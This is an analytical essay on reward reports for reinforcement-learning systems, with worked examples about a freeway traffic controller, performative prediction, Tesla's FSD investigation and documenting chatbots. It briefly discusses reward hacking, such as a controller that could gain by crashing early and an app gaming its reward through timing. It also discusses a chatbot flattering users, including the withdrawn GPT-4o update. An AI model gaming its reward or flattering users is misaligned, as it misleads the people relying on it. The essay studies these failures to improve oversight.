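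The designers fitted these parameters to typical traffic on that freeway, so the simulation used to train the controller hardly represents lorries. Their entry on stakeholders does list heavy vehicles with unusual acceleration among the road users the controller might disadvantage. But none of the six numbers gives a vehicle's type, so the controller, or anyone reading its data, could at best guess it from speeds and gaps.

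Assumptions about how other people behave may usually hold but fail in rare conditions. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues describe the 2016 blackout in South Australia. Extreme weather and low output from wind farms cut the capacity of the state's grid, which automatically drew more power from neighbouring Victoria. That overloaded the link between the two states, and the whole South Australian grid failed. The rules were ambiguous about what power companies had to do in abnormal conditions, and some companies did not act as the system's designers had assumed. No learning algorithm was to blame, but the designers of one can make the same kind of mistaken assumption. A useful environment entry would therefore record the range of conditions over which the designers had checked their assumptions about other people's behaviour.

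### Measurement and data flow

The freeway report explains its choice of sensors well. The cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, because extreme weather or a blocked lens can disable one of them. The method for checking the sensors is weaker. The designers compare the measured speeds and following distances with the values in their simulation, but if the two disagree, the simulation may be wrong. Detectors buried in the road would give an independent check.

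In the data flow entry, the designers commit to retraining the system at least every six weeks, to fit a schedule of public performance reports, and say they know of no problem with sampling bias. But the controller collects data only from subscribed cars and the vehicles next to them. If the early subscribers are mostly commuters in new cars, the data will include a lot of rush-hour traffic and few lorries driving at night. "No known issues" is hard to interpret unless the designers also state what share of traffic the data cover at each hour.

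Retraining can turn a small bias into a large one. Gilbert and colleagues mention predictive policing, where software sends more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 12 offences in the first and 10 in the second. The software sends three-quarters of the patrols to the first district. If the police then find 20 offences, split in proportion to the patrols, they record 15 in the first district and 5 in the second, bringing the totals to 27 and 15. If the same happens the next month, the totals become 42 and 20. Each round of data seems to confirm the last. A data-flow entry should include a warning that arrest records reflect where the police went as well as where crime happened.

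### How far ahead the system plans

The environment entry also covers the planning horizon. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that plans over too short a horizon and learns to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. This wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively, which may leave the road less safe.

A simplified calculation shows where the late braking comes from. The car travels at speed $v$, collects reward for keeping its speed up, and looks $T$ seconds ahead. It has no reason to slow down until it would reach the stop line within $T$ seconds, at which point the line is $vT$ metres away. Stopping within a distance $d$ takes a steady deceleration of $v^2/2d$, so the car needs

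$$\frac{v^2}{2vT} = \frac{v}{2T}$$

At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), a four-second horizon requires gentle braking of 1.9 metres per second squared. A one-second horizon requires 7.5, which is close to an emergency stop. A half-second horizon requires 15, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver, so the car runs the stop sign.

With too long a horizon, the car may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles ahead. If a queue three kilometres away will clear in 240 seconds, a car travelling at 15 metres per second would arrive after 200 seconds and wait for 40. At 12.5 metres per second it would arrive just as the queue clears, saving fuel without losing time. But a driver stuck behind it who turns off after one kilometre would lose 13 seconds, and the reward doesn't count that driver's time. The white paper warns of road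 rage and of accidents caused by human reactions to such driving.

A horizon can have limits in both time and space, and an entry should give both. The freeway controller's discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a reward loses half its weight after about 693 steps, or 2 minutes 19 seconds. At the target speed of 25 metres per second, a car crosses the 800-metre stretch in 32 seconds. The time horizon therefore covers a car's whole passage, but the reward excludes a jam on the street beyond the exit, however large the discount factor.

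Systems that plan over longer horizons also need more information. Researchers have simulated a recommender that plans for whether video creators will stay on the platform, which requires observing creators as well as viewers. Gilbert and colleagues imagine another that learns to recognise when a user is about to log off and intervenes. They call the danger inappropriate flow, meaning that information passes between people in different roles in ways that the norms of the setting don't allow. Someone who lingers over a video may expect similar suggestions, but probably doesn't expect the app to use that hesitation to keep them from logging off.

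### What the designers leave out

Designers also discard information deliberately, because a system with fewer inputs is easier to train. The white paper calls this pruning. A self-driving car could track the eye movements of pedestrians at the kerb to predict who is about to cross, or it could keep a standard distance from all other road users. The second approach is many orders of magnitude easier to train, but it ignores the glances and hand signals pedestrians use to settle who goes first.

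Gilbert and colleagues worry that when such cars become common, cities might redesign their streets to suit the cars' sensors, and public agencies would in effect hand over their authority to whoever chose the inputs. They call this regulatory capture, the economists' term for what happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. To illustrate the attitude that people should adapt to the cars, they quote Andrew Ng, a board member of the self-driving company drive.ai, who suggested working with government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" instead of building AI that could handle someone on a pogo stick.

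Gilbert and colleagues use Tesla as a real example. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, but Tesla chose to rely on cameras alone. This gave its engineers one kind of data and spared them the delays of combining several sensors, and the company said that its cameras were at least as good as human eyesight. They object that Tesla did not document how the change affected the cars' behaviour, such as their following distance, or what it saved. Without that information, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was good or bad for other road users.

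In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to examine how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility. Despite its name, this is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. NHTSA started with four crashes and now counts nine, one of them fatal. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes as the step that typically precedes a recall.

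A car that relies on cameras has to detect when glare, fog or dust has blinded them. FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, drawing on Reuters, reports that Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" when it stopped using radar. NHTSA (2026) is focusing its analysis on whether this system detects the problem and alerts the driver in time to respond. Tesla has updated the system, but according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

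In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a further demand for records, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It covers an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", according to an Electrek story relayed in 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). If the title is a fair guide, the document already contains part of the entry that Gilbert and colleagues wanted.

None of this proves that cars with radar would have crashed less. Nine crashes are few for 3.2 million vehicles, and to interpret that number we would need to know how far the vehicles drove in fog and how often similar cars with radar crashed. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) also reports that, on the day of the July letter, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Tesla vehicles, citing little demonstrated hazard. There is a stronger case for criticising the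 missing documentation than the use of cameras without radar. A measurement entry in 2021 would have required Tesla to state in what conditions its cameras stop being reliable and how it knew that the car would detect this.

### Three kinds of feedback

The environment entry separates the changes that the optimisation takes into account from those left outside. To do this, Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, which one can write as follows:

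$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t) \qquad\quad \theta' = U(\theta, D) \qquad\quad P' = F(P, \pi_\theta)$$

The first formula describes control feedback. The policy $\pi$, with its settings $\theta$ fixed, turns each observation $o_t$ into an action $a_t$, which affects the next observation. The second describes behaviour feedback, in which an update rule $U$ uses data $D$ gathered in use to change the settings from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. This includes both updates an algorithm makes every minute and updates engineers make once a year. The third describes exogenous feedback, in which people and institutions respond to the policy and so change the domain's behaviour from $P$ to $P'$. The designers' specification doesn't include $F$, the rule for this change, and usually nobody knows what it is.

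| Kind of feedback | Thermostat | Video recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Control | It turns the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C | It picks the next video from the user's viewing history |
| Behaviour | It learns that the radiators stay hot, and starts switching off at 20°C | It retrains on last week's viewing and shows more of what people finished |
| Exogenous | Households come to expect a warm kitchen at six, and the town's demand for power peaks at half past five | Video-makers turn to outrage because it gets recommended |

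The boundaries depend on the specification. If the recommender's designers add video-makers to the state and lengthen the horizon, the system can then plan for the turn to outrage. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this will often work, because it requires rich enough observations and a long enough horizon. They think some exogenous feedback will always remain, so they want people to keep watching for it after release.

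### Exogenous feedback and ordinary drift

Engineers call it distribution shift when a system receives data unlike the data it learned from. Often the system didn't cause the change. For example, a cold winter changes the inputs of every thermostat in town, and a World Cup changes what people watch. Exogenous feedback also changes the inputs, but the system helps cause it, so the way to identify it is to ask whether the change would have happened without the system.

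The effects of a cold winter and of exogenous feedback can look identical in logged data, but they call for different remedies. After a cold winter, retraining on new data is usually enough. With exogenous feedback, retraining may only lead people to adapt again. The white paper gives the example of a celebrity's face in a video's thumbnail, which at first predicts clicks well. Once a recommender acts on this, makers of poor videos add celebrities too, and the face becomes a worse predictor. Engineers retrain the model, and the video-makers look for another trick. Theorists have shown that repeated retraining can work in idealised settings, but Gilbert and colleagues warn that in general the results can be complex and unwieldy. They add that a model can become more accurate because its audience has become more predictable, which may be undesirable.

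To distinguish the system's effects from outside causes, a company needs a comparison group that the system hasn't affected. For example, it could introduce smart thermostats in half the towns of a region and compare peaks in demand between the two halves. This is harder for a video recommender, because the same people make videos for all its users, and a new version affects them even if some viewers don't have it. An entry that attributes a change to outside causes should therefore include the comparison that supports this.

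Route-planning apps caused trouble in Los Gatos, California, by sending drivers through the town's streets to avoid congestion elsewhere. Gilbert and colleagues blame a shortcut that scaled poorly. Suppose the highway takes 25 minutes, and the route through town takes 15 minutes plus one more for every 20 cars per hour that the app sends there. The first few drivers save almost ten minutes. At 200 cars an hour the two routes take the same time, and at 400 the shortcut takes 35 minutes. If an app uses current traffic to choose each driver's route separately, its advice goes from good to bad as more drivers follow it.

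Once the app detects the jam, it sends people back to the highway, which is control feedback. In Los Gatos this was too slow. The town's director of parks and public works said in 2018 that the apps were "not able to respond fast enough to the overload they have created". The jam is exogenous feedback if the designers treat travel times as given, but it becomes part of the environment if they model how their advice affects traffic. Even then, they may leave out the people who live along the shortcut. The evidence is thin, since Gilbert and colleagues rely on a single newspaper article, and an official's judgement doesn't measure how many of the cars the apps had sent. But an environment entry could state the faulty assumption in one line: "We assume that our recommendations do not affect travel times."

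### Four design choices and four risks

The white paper arranges these dangers in a table, which pairs each design choice with one main risk:

| Design choice | Main risk | Kind of feedback | Parts of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the horizon | Inappropriate flow | All three | The policy and the possible actions |
| Choosing the reward | Reward hacking | Behaviour | The reward |
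| Leaving information out | Regulatory capture | Control | States and actions |
| Training several agents together | Goodhart's law | Exogenous | Observations |

The last row concerns systems in which several agents learn at once and adapt to one another, such as rival fleets of self-driving cars. The white paper cites the 2010 "flash crash" as a warning, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly erased about a trillion dollars in market value. It recommends that designers of such systems show how they have contained possible losses and list the simulated conditions in which they tested the agents, so that regulators can check them.

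The pairings are looser than the table suggests. This table lists states under control, but another in the same paper connects them with exogenous feedback. A later table, on branches of law, leaves out inappropriate flow. The examples don't always fit the pairings either. Tesla pruned its information, and its regulator responded with an investigation, which is close to the opposite of capture. Video-makers who chase clicks illustrate Goodhart's law even when the platform trains only one agent. The app that saves its best videos for midnight hacks its reward by using the time, an observation its designers could have withheld. Designers can still use the table as a checklist if they check every risk against every choice.

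### A feature left out for privacy

Designers sometimes have a good reason to leave out a feature, even though the omission hides a harm. The freeway report comes close to such a case. In the story, its controller slowed diesel vehicles down, and residents of nearby Emeryville later complained that these vehicles were driving through their streets instead. California's transport department, Caltrans, could tell diesel vehicles from others, but it couldn't have done so if the designers had decided never to record a vehicle's type. They would have had a good reason for that decision, since an unusual vehicle seen at the same place and time every day is easy to trace to its owner.

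Say 1,000 vehicles an hour use the exit, 100 of them diesel, and each used to take 60 seconds to get through. With the controller, the diesel vehicles take 90 seconds and the rest take 54. The average is

$$\frac{900 \times 54 + 100 \times 90}{1000} = 57.6$$

so the official figures show a 4% improvement, while one driver in ten has a journey 50% longer.

Leaving out the vehicle's type doesn't stop the controller from treating diesel vehicles differently. A heavy vehicle pulls away slowly and leaves long gaps, and the controller observes speeds and gaps. The omission mainly prevents people from noticing. The way out is to separate what the controller observes from what its overseers measure. Caltrans could count vehicles by type at the roadside for one week in every six, keep only hourly totals and never pass them to the controller. A useful entry might then read:

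| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature left out | Vehicle type, because with time and place it could identify a driver |
| Who might lose by it | Drivers of heavy vehicles, and people who live on alternative routes |
| Can the controller infer it? | Partly, from speeds and gaps |
| Separate check | Roadside timings by type, one week in six, stored as hourly averages and counts |
| Limit | Review the controller if the average time for any type rises by more than 10% |
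| Still unknown | Effects on vehicles too rare to count without identifying their owners |

The designers can't fill the last row by collecting more data without giving up the privacy they set out to protect. If a single adapted van uses the exit each day, nobody will learn of the problem until its driver complains, so the entry should list who will receive the complaint.

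## Why and how the report is revised

Gilbert and colleagues set no schedule for revising the example report on DeepMind's game-playing programs because they did not expect any revisions. A Go board has the same 361 points no matter how strong the program playing on it is. Most products operate in less stable environments. The argument for revising their reports has three premises.

The argument for revising the report has three premises. First, releasing a system changes its domain. A traffic forecast, unlike a weather forecast, changes what it predicts, because drivers act on it. Second, the system then receives different data from the changed domain, which changes its behaviour. This is most obvious when engineers retrain the policy, but even a fixed policy acts differently on different inputs. Third, a report written at release describes the old domain and behaviour, so parts of it become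 false.

Only parts of a report go out of date. The reward formula stays true until somebody edits the code. The entries most at risk are those about the world, such as the environment, the conditions in which measurements are valid, and the test results. The argument for revision also doesn't establish how fast these entries go out of date. It could take a week or a decade.

### Predictions that change what they predict

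Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would lead people to act in ways that made it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome varies with the forecast without sudden jumps and stays within fixed limits, at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has read it.

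Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper with the same main title, brought the idea into machine learning. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy for the resulting change in the data is to retrain, which they write as

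$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)} \, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the settings of the current model, $D(\theta_t)$ for the distribution of data once that model is in use, and $\ell$ for a measure of error. The next model is the one with the smallest average error on data that the current model helped to produce.

Suppose the video app predicts how many minutes a user will spend on cooking videos, and displays them more prominently the higher the prediction. The true average turns out to be 10 minutes plus half of the last prediction. Starting from a prediction of 0, users watch for 10 minutes, so the retrained model predicts 10. Users then watch for 15 minutes, so the next model predicts 15, and so on through 17.5 and 18.75 towards 20. The predictions settle there because $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20$. Replacing 0.5 with other coefficients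 gives very different results:

| Coefficient | Successive predictions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | They approach 20 |
| 0.9 | 0, 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4 | They approach 100, slowly |
| 1 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | They rise by 10 each time |
| 1.5 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.3 | They rise faster and faster |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | They swing around 6.67 and approach it |

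With a coefficient of 1 or more, retraining never catches up with the changes it causes. A real app would eventually hit a limit that the formula omits, because an evening has only so many minutes. The negative coefficient suits forecasts that push the outcome away from what they predicted, as when drivers crowd a road because an app predicted that it would be empty.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ as the furthest the distribution of data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. Retraining settles on a single stable model if

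$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the error curve bends, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes as the settings or the data change. For squared error in the video example both equal 2, so the limit is 1, as in the table. At or above the limit, retraining can fail to settle. The practical difficulty is that a company seldom knows $\varepsilon$ before release, because it depends on how people will react.

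### When the predictions settle

Once the app predicts 20 minutes and users watch for 20, its engineers have no error to correct. But users would watch for only 10 minutes if the app predicted 0, so half of the viewing comes from the app's influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because new data always match the model's predictions. A company that revised its reward report only when accuracy fell would stop revising it at this point, even though viewing had doubled from its original level.

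A stable prediction isn't always the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. If heads has a 70% chance, plus a tenth of a percentage point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%, retraining settles on a forecast of 72.2%, which matches the coin's actual odds. But a forecast of 75% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.2000 against 0.2006), even though heads then comes up only 72.5% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A report that lists accuracy as a performance metric should include whether an improvement came from learning or steering, if known.

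Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how to measure a system's influence from a record of its past versions. Take the predictions 10, 15 and 17.5. Dividing the second change by the first gives the coefficient:

$$\frac{17.5 - 15}{15 - 10} = 0.5$$

The fixed part is then $15 - 0.5 \times 10 = 10$, and the predictions will settle at $10 / (1 - 0.5) = 20$. An engineer could calculate this after three versions, but only if someone had kept the earlier predictions, which is a good practical reason to keep a changelog.

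The method gives wrong answers if the world is also changing for other reasons. Suppose a cold spell permanently raises the fixed part from 10 to 12 just before the third measurement. The third prediction becomes $12 + 0.5 \times 15 = 19.5$. The same calculation now gives a coefficient of 0.9 and a final value of 60, but the predictions will actually settle at 24. Engineers therefore need to log outside events alongside their own changes, even those that seem unrelated to the software.

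Hardt also finds that retraining can settle even when the feedback is strong, if engineers add a penalty on large predictions, called regularisation. With a coefficient of 1.5, a suitable penalty halves each new prediction, so the sequence runs 0, 5, 8.75 and on towards 20. But when the app predicts 20, users actually watch for $10 + 1.5 \times 20 = 40$ minutes, so the predictions settle at half the true value. On Hardt's account, regularisation preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers, and that may be good enough for ordering a feed.

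Even the ranking stays the same only if promotion affects all videos about equally. Hardt's equations allow for unequal effects, which can reverse the order. For example, a careful documentary with a fixed part of 10 and a coefficient of 0.5 settles at 20 minutes, while a rant with a fixed part of 8 and a coefficient of 0.8 settles at 40.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) gives performative effects a more political reading. It treats them as the basic condition of all applied machine learning, and recommends continuous institutional engagement over searching for an equilibrium. Regularly revising a report could be one form of that engagement. The mathematics is still useful for estimating how fast a description will become outdated, but it can't be used to decide whether 20 minutes of cooking videos is too many.

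### Would a series of model cards do?

Gilbert and colleagues give three replies, some stronger than others, to the possible objection that a company can already track changes by issuing a new model card with every release.

Their first reply is that the effects of a deployed system change over time, and that successive updates can undo earlier efforts to reduce harm. This alone doesn't answer the objection, since a series of cards is meant to show change. The video app example is a stronger answer. Each new card would correctly state that the latest model fits the latest data, but a reader could go through the whole series without learning that the predictions had caused viewing to double.

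Their second reply is that model cards leave out the designers' reasons and expectations. This is more convincing, because nobody can later check an assumption that was never written down. But a company could add questions about those reasons and expectations to its model card, so this is an argument for better questions much more than for a document with a new name.

Gilbert and colleagues also point out that many people use a model through an interface that stays the same when the company replaces the model behind it. A customer with last year's model card can't tell whether it describes the current model. Companies have made such updates without announcing them, and researchers have studied these cases. A reward report would help only if the company added an entry for every such change, and a dated model card would work equally well.

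Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, make a stronger case based on systems with many parts. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 has a classifier for detecting users who deliberately mislead it. That classifier depends on feedback from users, ratings from paid crowdworkers and other safety classifiers. They argue that a separate model card for each component would not help anyone understand a failure, because the failure may come from how the components interact.

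In the same paper, Mehta and colleagues concede that reward reports don't themselves track a system's performance on key metrics over time. They propose adding regular standardised tests and sorting users' complaints by the same metrics. The concession is significant because Gilbert co-wrote the paper. It suggests that a company needs repeated measurements of the kind found in model cards as well as a reward report that explains them.

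### Cadence, triggers and changelog

The last part of the template covers system maintenance. It starts with the reporting cadence, which is how often the authors will revisit the report, and their reasons for choosing that interval. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues recommend an interval that suits the domain and its vulnerabilities. In the example reports, the freeway controller's overseers meet about every six weeks, while the MovieLens researchers update their report with each major change to the site. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain BlenderBot 3.

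The watch-time example gives some idea of how to choose. If engineers retrain every six weeks and the coefficient is 0.5, the predictions cover 94% of the distance to their final value in four rounds, or about half a year. Frequent revisions are most valuable in that period. With a coefficient of 0.9, the predictions take 22 rounds, or two and a half years, to cover even 90%. Each step then looks harmless. For example, a busy team could easily dismiss the rise of about 5% between the tenth and eleventh rounds, from 65.1 to 68.6, even though the prediction has risen almost sevenfold since the first round. Authors should therefore compare each new version with the first one as well as with the last.

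An update trigger is a condition that prompts a revision before the next scheduled date. The template suggests either giving a group of stakeholders the power to demand an audit or defining a safety threshold for a metric. Both are more demanding than the triggers in the example reports. The MovieLens researchers would reconsider their design after "a large change" in an oversight metric or if many users complained on a forum. The example report for BlenderBot 3 suggests that an update might follow a public controversy on the scale of the one over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users tricked into posting offensive messages on Twitter in 2016. Meta's team had not specified any such condition, and a scandal is a poor trigger because the report would be updated only after the harm had become widely known.

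Returning to the previous version when a trigger fires may not undo the newer version's effects. In their theory of performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model always produces the same data, whenever a company releases it. But video-makers who have spent a year learning that outrage gets recommended may not forget it when the old recommender returns. A quick reversal, like OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, leaves people less time to adapt to the newer version.

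The changelog contains the date of each update, the reason for it and the lessons learned. The best instruction for writing one is in the BlenderBot example, where Gilbert and colleagues ask designers to write down, before a scheduled change, how they expect the system to behave, and to check those expectations at the next update. Without a prior statement, almost any result can look like what the team intended.

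The expectation has to be specific enough that results could show it was wrong. Almost no result would clearly contradict "We expect the bot's replies to improve." Users marked 1.15% of BlenderBot 3's replies as off topic, so a better entry might be "We expect this share to fall below 1% within six weeks, with no rise in replies marked as rude." Even then, the results would need careful interpretation, because users rated very few replies. Meta had made no updates to the bot by January 2023, so the example includes the instruction but doesn't show anyone following it.

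### The freeway controller's reward

The freeway report is the only example in which Gilbert and colleagues imagine a system's overseers holding regular meetings after release. To follow what happens, it helps to know what the controller was trying to achieve. Its reward at each step is

$$r = V - |V - v| - 0.1 \sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - h_i)$$

where $v$ is the overall speed of the traffic and $V$ is the desired speed, 25 metres per second. For each subscribed car $i$, $h_i$ is the gap to the vehicle in front, in seconds. A gap shorter than 1 second incurs a penalty, with a weight of 0.1.

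Suppose the traffic is moving at 20 metres per second and two cars have subscribed, with gaps of 0.6 and 1.2 seconds. Only the first car is too close, by 0.4 seconds, so the reward is

$$25 - 5 - 0.1 \times (0.4 + 0) = 19.96$$

The constant 25 at the start, which is added at every step, matters because a collision ends the simulation. Without it, each step in this example would earn −5.04, and the controller could improve its total by causing a crash as early as possible. Adding 25 raises each step's reward to about 20, so a crash lowers the total by about that much for every step it cuts off.

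The penalty for close following is far smaller. A gap can't be shorter than zero, so the penalty for one car can never exceed $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. Bringing the traffic 1 metre per second closer to the desired speed adds 1 to the reward, as much as the largest possible penalty for ten cars takes away. In the entry on explainability, Gilbert and colleagues describe the reward in ordinary language as avoiding collisions, keeping a consistent speed and keeping a steady following distance. A city official who read only that description might reasonably assume that speed and following distance counted about equally. Near misses are also among the most important triggers for a review, although the reward barely discourages them.

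The discount factor also limits how far ahead the controller plans. With a factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.2 seconds, a reward's weight halves about every 2.3 minutes ($0.999^{693} \approx 0.5$). An effect half an hour away would have about 1/8,000 of the weight of an immediate one. So even if the designers had included the surrounding streets in the reward, a jam that took half an hour to form there would hardly have affected the controller's behaviour.

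### Six versions in eight months

The report's changelog runs from October 2020 to June 2021:

| Version | Date | What happened | Change to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 October 2020 | The designers drafted the report from simulations | Not yet in use |
| 0.2 | 1 January 2021 | The trial on the real freeway began | First release |
| 0.3 | 14 February | The controller earned less reward than the simulations had predicted | Training on 800 metres of road instead of 500 |
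| 0.4 | 1 April | Caltrans reported that the controller was slowing diesel vehicles | None |
| 0.5 | 15 May | Officials noted a "significant decline" in diesel traffic at the exit | None |
| 0.6 | 12 June | Residents' complaints led to an emergency meeting | None yet |

Apart from routine retraining, the overseers changed the controller only once after its release. That change, in version 0.3, shows the process working well. The real controller had fallen short of what the simulations predicted, which prompted a technical review. The engineers considered whether the formula for human drivers had the wrong parameters or the 500 metres of simulated road was too short for stop-and-go waves to develop. They compared the parameters with traffic data from 2019, decided that the parameters were representative, and lengthened the simulated road. The shortfall then appeared to go away.

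The entry would be more persuasive if it included the size of the shortfall before and after the change. Without those numbers, a reader can't tell whether the longer road removed all or most of it. Data from 2019 were also a doubtful check on traffic in early 2021, because the pandemic had changed how people travelled. The designers of a real system would have needed newer counts to rule out the first explanation.

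Next, in April, Caltrans officials told the public works departments of Berkeley and Oakland that the controller was slowing diesel vehicles within 800 metres of the exit. The officials agreed to add diesel throughput and congestion to the oversight metrics. They left the controller unchanged because they had seen no increase in accidents or driver complaints.

Gilbert and colleagues don't explain why the controller slowed diesel vehicles, but the reason may be that the reward formula uses a single speed for all the traffic. If vehicles that pull away slowly go elsewhere, that speed probably rises, and the controller's reward increases. The diverted vehicles ended up on residential streets, which the reward didn't cover.

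At the regular meeting in May, the officials discussed the new metrics and noted the decline in diesel traffic, but made no substantial changes. Four weeks later, the two public works departments called an emergency meeting because residents near Emeryville were complaining about a large increase in noise and a slight increase in air pollution from diesel vehicles. Caltrans officials reviewed the changelog and concluded that the controller had been diverting these vehicles away from the exit.

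The meeting set up a Diesel Vehicle Taskforce to talk to drivers and recommend changes within two regular meetings, or about twelve weeks. The options were to train the controller to behave properly around diesel vehicles, or for Emeryville to restrict those vehicles on its residential streets. The restriction would have removed the drivers' way around the controller without changing how the controller behaved. The taskforce could take until early September to report, five months after the April entry.

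### Why the warning in April wasn't enough

The changelog did help in June. Without it, officials would have known that residents were angry but had no obvious reason to connect this to software on a freeway. The April entry gave them a likely cause and recorded why they had done nothing at the time. It showed that they had looked for accidents and complaints from drivers but had not considered people who lived nearby.

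The officials had most of the information they needed in May, but nothing obliged them to act on it. Under the section on triggers, Caltrans can decide whether a "significant" shift in an oversight metric prompts a new report. The agencies were to agree on what counted as significant, but they never set a figure. The May entry uses the word "significant", so the trigger had arguably been met. Officials were also supposed to give the size of the shift, their best explanation and, if possible, an alternative design, but the entry includes none of these.

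The new metrics were hard to interpret, too. The oversight section treats higher throughput as good and higher congestion as bad. In May both had fallen for diesel vehicles, so one metric had got worse and the other better. A count of lorries on the nearby streets would have settled the matter, but the agencies measured only the exit. (The section on failure modes adds to the confusion by stating that congestion for diesel vehicles had increased.)

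Retraining may have made the problem worse. The agencies had agreed to retrain the controller after every regular meeting, with Caltrans deciding when to update the training data. If Caltrans used recent data from the exit, each update would have included fewer diesel vehicles, because the controller had already led some to avoid the exit. The controller would then have had even less training in handling them.

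Emeryville also had no formal say, because only Berkeley and Oakland could contest the controller's performance at the meetings held every six weeks. Emeryville's residents had to complain to the governments of these neighbouring cities, which could invite public comments. Caltrans could choose whether to include those comments in the report.

Mehta and colleagues describe a stricter model from American environmental law, under which federal agencies preparing environmental impact statements had to respond to every public comment. The responses took up fifteen pages in a 1977 statement on an oil reserve in Texas. A 2020 project drew about 59,000 comments, more than most agencies have the staff to handle properly. Mehta and colleagues also warn that the statements often became justifications for projects instead of a way to hold anyone accountable for the projects' effects. A reward report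 could likewise become a justification for the system it describes if each complaint led to a new paragraph but no change to the system.

The freeway report gives conflicting dates for the first mention of diesel vehicles. The section on failure modes places it in version 0.3, while the changelog and the section on engineering tricks place it in version 0.4. The difference is only 46 days, but it affects the diagnosis. If officials had noticed the problem by version 0.3, it came from the original controller. If they first noticed it in version 0.4, the switch to 800 metres might have caused it or made it worse. Gilbert and colleagues state that every earlier version had the fault, but they give no measurements from before the switch.

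The oversight metrics that officials added in version 0.4 are also missing from the list of oversight metrics in version 0.6. This is the opposite of the mistake in the MovieLens report, where the changelog left out a change to the reward. Software teams avoid both mistakes with version control, which automatically lists every line that differs between two versions. If reports were tracked this way, their authors would only have to write the reasons for the changes.

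Since the deployment is imaginary, none of this is evidence about how often real officials would ignore a warning. Gilbert and colleagues deserve credit for writing a story in which their own format works slowly and imperfectly. The story also helps readers see what a better April entry would have contained, for example: "We expect diesel traffic at the exit to stay within 5% of its current level. If it falls further, Caltrans will suspend the controller within a week and count diesel vehicles on the nearest residential streets."

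With that entry, the officials would probably have had to suspend the controller in May. But they began to track diesel traffic only in April, three months after release, so "its current level" would already have excluded any drivers who had left since January. To measure that loss, somebody would have had to count diesel vehicles before the controller was switched on.

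## What a reward report for a language model would record

In the freeway story, officials could read the controller's whole reward in one line. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is harder to describe because its training combines rewards from several sources, and people at the company then decide which of the resulting models to release.

### A conversation in reinforcement-learning terms

Gilbert and colleagues apply their vocabulary to a chatbot. The state is the text of the conversation, and the observations are the part of it that fits into the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. An action is the string of tokens (words and pieces of words) that makes up a reply. The dynamics are the user's responses, which move the conversation on. The reward is any metric that shapes the model's behaviour, from its error in predicting text during early training to the thumbs-up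 and thumbs-down that users click later.

Suppose a user asks the chatbot what it thinks of their plan to put their savings into a café. It could reply frankly that the rent would use up the profits, or call the plan brilliant. The user's next message will depend on which reply they get, so the reply changes the state, much as the choice of video does in the video app.

Gilbert and colleagues mistakenly describe the context window as the "time horizon". The window limits how far back the model can read, whereas a planning horizon is how far ahead rewards are counted. A model that can read 300 pages of conversation may have learned entirely from rewards for single replies, which would make its horizon one step. A report should give both figures. The difference matters a great deal for the café, because a thumbs-up arrives within seconds and a bankruptcy may take a year.

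The mapping also conflates two feedback loops. During training, a computer calculates a reward for each reply and adjusts the model to increase that reward. Over successive releases, a company watches how people use one model and builds the next based on what it sees.

| | Training | Successive releases |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's internal settings | The model that people use, and the recipe for the next one |
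| What counts as success | A computed reward for each reply | Test results, user ratings, usage figures and the judgement of staff |
| How often | Many times within one training run | For GPT-4o, five major updates in about a year |
| Could anyone write down the target? | Yes, the engineers have the code | Only in part |

A reward report has to cover both what the computer adds up during training and how managers decide on releases, including that they cancel any release users don't like.

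### How comparisons become a reward

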